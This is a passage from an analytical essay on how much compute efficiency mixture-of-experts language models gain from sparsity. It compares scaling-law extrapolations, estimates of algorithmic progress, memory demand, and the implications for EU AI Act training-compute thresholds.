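The factor of six comes from Apple's experiments with about 1 in 32 experts active. With the same compute, the best sparse model had about 2.5 times fewer active parameters than the best dense model, and so trained on 2.5 times as many tokens. The sparse model can match the dense model's loss with a sixth of the compute, which reduces its active parameters and tokens each by a factor of about 2.5 (the square root of six). It then has a sixth as many active parameters as the dense model but trains on the same number of tokens, so it saves compute but no text. A developer who spent Llama's whole compute budget on the sparse design would want about 160 billion active parameters and 37 trillion tokens.

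The arithmetic is right, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The factor of six, measured at up to 10²¹ FLOPs, still holds at a budget 6,000 times larger.
- Llama 3 405B had a good balance of size and text. It trained on 37 tokens per parameter.
- Both models use equally good data and training methods, and equal loss means equal ability.
- Nearly all the active parameters are in the experts. If a third of them were elsewhere, as in Kimi K2, the total would be about 1.5 trillion.

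The first assumption matters most.

### Why a single multiplier misleads

The table extends two scaling laws to the budgets of large training runs, for models with about 3% of their experts active. The Ling column uses the law of Tian and colleagues with small experts (G = 12), and the other column uses the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues with 32 full-sized experts.

| MoE training budget (FLOPs) | EL, Ling law | EL, joint law |
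|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10²² | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 18.2 | 5.0 |

The runs used to fit the Ling law stop at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the law gives an EL of 5.1. The budget in the last row is more than 300,000 times larger. If the advantage stopped growing at the edge of the tested range, an MoE run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would match a dense run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs instead of 1.8 × 10²⁷. The one test beyond that range, Ling-mini-beta, supports an EL of 5 to 6, which fits a constant advantage at least as well as a growing one.

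Read literally, the 2022 law implies that the advantage shrinks with size, and that a model with 70 billion active parameters and 64 experts matches a dense model only about 1.5 times its active size. Nesov's MoE model would then match a dense training run of about 10²⁵ FLOPs. The joint law gives 2.8 × 10²⁵ and the Ling law gives 8.7 × 10²⁵. Nesov's figure is in the middle of this ninefold range. The low end is the least likely, because the 2022 law was fitted to models that all trained on the same amount of text.

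Released models have the same problem. The next table assumes the best expert size and gives two versions of the dense equivalent, one that holds EL at its value for 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and one that extrapolates the Ling law.

| Model | Activation ratio | Training FLOPs | Dense equivalent, EL constant | Dense equivalent, EL growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's example | 3.1% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
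| Kimi K2 | 2.3% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.6% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

These figures cover only the benefit of sparsity. They say nothing about data quality or later training, which can matter more.

### How much of algorithmic progress comes from mixtures of experts

Researchers measure algorithmic progress much as Tian and colleagues measure EL, except that they compare a newer method with an older one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, for models at the 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers (352-fold) and from better balancing model size against the amount of training text (3.7-fold). They attributed at most a twofold gain to mixtures of experts, or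 no more than about 9% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

They took the gain of 2 from earlier comparisons rather than testing MoE models themselves, and those comparisons are a poor guide to current designs. One covered image models. Another, the StepFun study, compared dense and MoE models of the same total size, which excluded most of the benefit of storing more parameters. A commenter in the online discussion *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* objected that the gain is about 3 with 1 in 8 experts active and 6 with 1 in 32, and that comparisons miss much of this unless each model trains on its own best number of tokens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also starts from 2, but suggests 3 to allow for the refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain is larger than 2 and grows with compute,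 citing 7 from the Ling team and 20 from Krajewski and colleagues. The 20 is probably too high, because that study did not tune its settings for each budget.

Much of this disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. At 10²² FLOPs, the Ling law gives an EL of 2.4 for an activation ratio of 25%, which Mixtral used in December 2023. A factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for the best-known open design of that year, although sparser research models already existed. At 3.1%, close to DeepSeek-V3's ratio a year later, the law gives 7.2. This threefold increase came after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

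Estimates of total progress are higher than a threefold gain in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates software progress, including better data, at around 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring about a millionfold gain. Even the extrapolated Ling law gives DeepSeek-V3 an EL of only about 12, which leaves a factor of more than 80,000 to other sources of progress. Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to better data and to methods, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

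DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of sparsity. It used about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* credits three techniques: a more compact form of attention, changes to the MoE design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. The Ling law predicts a saving close to tenfold from sparsity alone, so either the other two techniques and better data contributed very little or the extrapolated EL is too high.

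Patel and Han (2026) give a cleaner comparison at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models with the methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better text gave a 12.0× gain and better model recipes gave 3.7×. The recipe improvements they list do not include mixtures of experts. The Ling law, which covers this budget, gives an EL of 3.6 for a ratio of 3.1% and small experts, about as much as all the other recipe changes together. The gains from MoE and from the other recipe changes may not multiply in full. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they measured a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. Patel and Han also measured scores on easy benchmarks instead of loss, and they think MoE models are valuable mainly because they make larger amounts of compute usable.

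Studies that compare released models can miss the benefit of sparsity entirely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier. If leading developers use similar activation ratios, sparsity helps them all about equally, so even a large benefit would explain little of the difference in performance between their models.

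### Whether the gain can be repeated

A forecaster who extends past progress into the future assumes that developers will keep finding gains of the same size. A lower activation ratio is a poor candidate for this. At a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, the Ling law gives these values:

| Activation ratio | EL | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 | |
| 3.1% | 11.5 | 4.0 times |
| 0.4% | 22.8 | 2.0 times |
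| approaching 0 | 27.1 | 1.2 times |

The second and third rows each have eight times as many experts as the row above. Most large open models are already near the second row, so at this budget they could gain at most another factor of 2.4, however many experts they added. The maximum total gain rises with the budget, from a factor of 7.7 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 51 at 10²⁶, though its exact value is uncertain.

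The benefit of an unchanged design could also grow with compute budgets. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the EL of a model with a 3.1% ratio would rise by about 15% a year under the Ling law and 6% under the joint law. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the advantage of MoE models over dense transformers is a constant factor of 2, so in their account MoE models make no yearly progress relative to dense transformers, although they improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Adding the growth in EL to a separate estimate of algorithmic progress would count it twice if the estimate already includes it.

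### Memory demand

Forecasts of chip demand based only on FLOPs will underestimate how much memory developers need. At two bytes per parameter, Nesov's MoE model takes 4 terabytes of memory and Llama 3 405B takes 0.81. The MoE model needs five times the memory with a sixth of the training compute, or nearly 30 times as much memory per FLOP. Lowering its activation ratio from 3.1% to 0.4% would raise its total size to about 16 trillion parameters, or 32 terabytes, and at most double its EL.

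Sparsity does not always increase memory demand, but the MoE designs that beat dense models at equal memory save much less compute. A forecast that assumes an EL of 7 or more should also assume the extra memory it requires.

Total size affects the cost of running a model too. Epoch AI estimates that an MoE model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total size, but more than a dense model with the same active size. A forecaster therefore cannot infer a closed model's total or active size from its price without knowing the activation ratio.

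### Rules based on training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting only active parameters for MoE models. This measures the computation correctly but puts all three models in the earlier table below the threshold, while their dense equivalents are above it even if EL stays constant. Counting total parameters would err in the other direction, giving Kimi K2 a figure of 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 32 times what its training used.

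Whether this is a flaw depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and propose raising it to 10²⁶ because it now captures too many. If all the leading developers use similar activation ratios, ranking their models by raw FLOPs is still roughly correct. A threshold meant to capture every model above a fixed level of ability would have to fall as models became sparser. Converting each model to its dense equivalent would be hard to defend in law, since the two versions in the table differ by more than a factor of 2.5. The Commission can avoid the conversion, because the Act also lets it classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

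Sparsity also complicates enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A very sparse model would stand out even if its developer reported compute honestly, so regulators would need to know the activation ratio to interpret the result. They also recommend estimating training compute a second way, from the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the MFU. For language models, they put typical MFU at 20% to 60%. Marin achieved 21.5%, so a regulator who assumed 40% would estimate its compute at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs instead of 2.5 × 10²⁴.

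A developer can also build an MoE model from models it has already trained. Erben and colleagues ask whether combining ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs each should count as 10²⁶ FLOPs. They recommend counting only the largest model, because the combination mostly reuses existing abilities. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way and that regulators may have to change the rule.

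Some proposals would cap the compute used in training runs. Forethought discusses a cap of 10²⁴ FLOPs, whose supporters also want to restrict research because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Under such a cap, the benefit of MoE models could no longer grow with the compute budget. Developers could still lower the activation ratio, but by the Ling law a design at 3.1% would gain at most the remaining factor of 2.4, less than one year of progress at that assumed threefold rate. Forethought concludes that caps would be more effective than earlier estimates suggest if most progress depends on growing compute. This applies to sparsity only if its advantage grows with compute, as the Ling law predicts, because a cap would not reduce a constant advantage.
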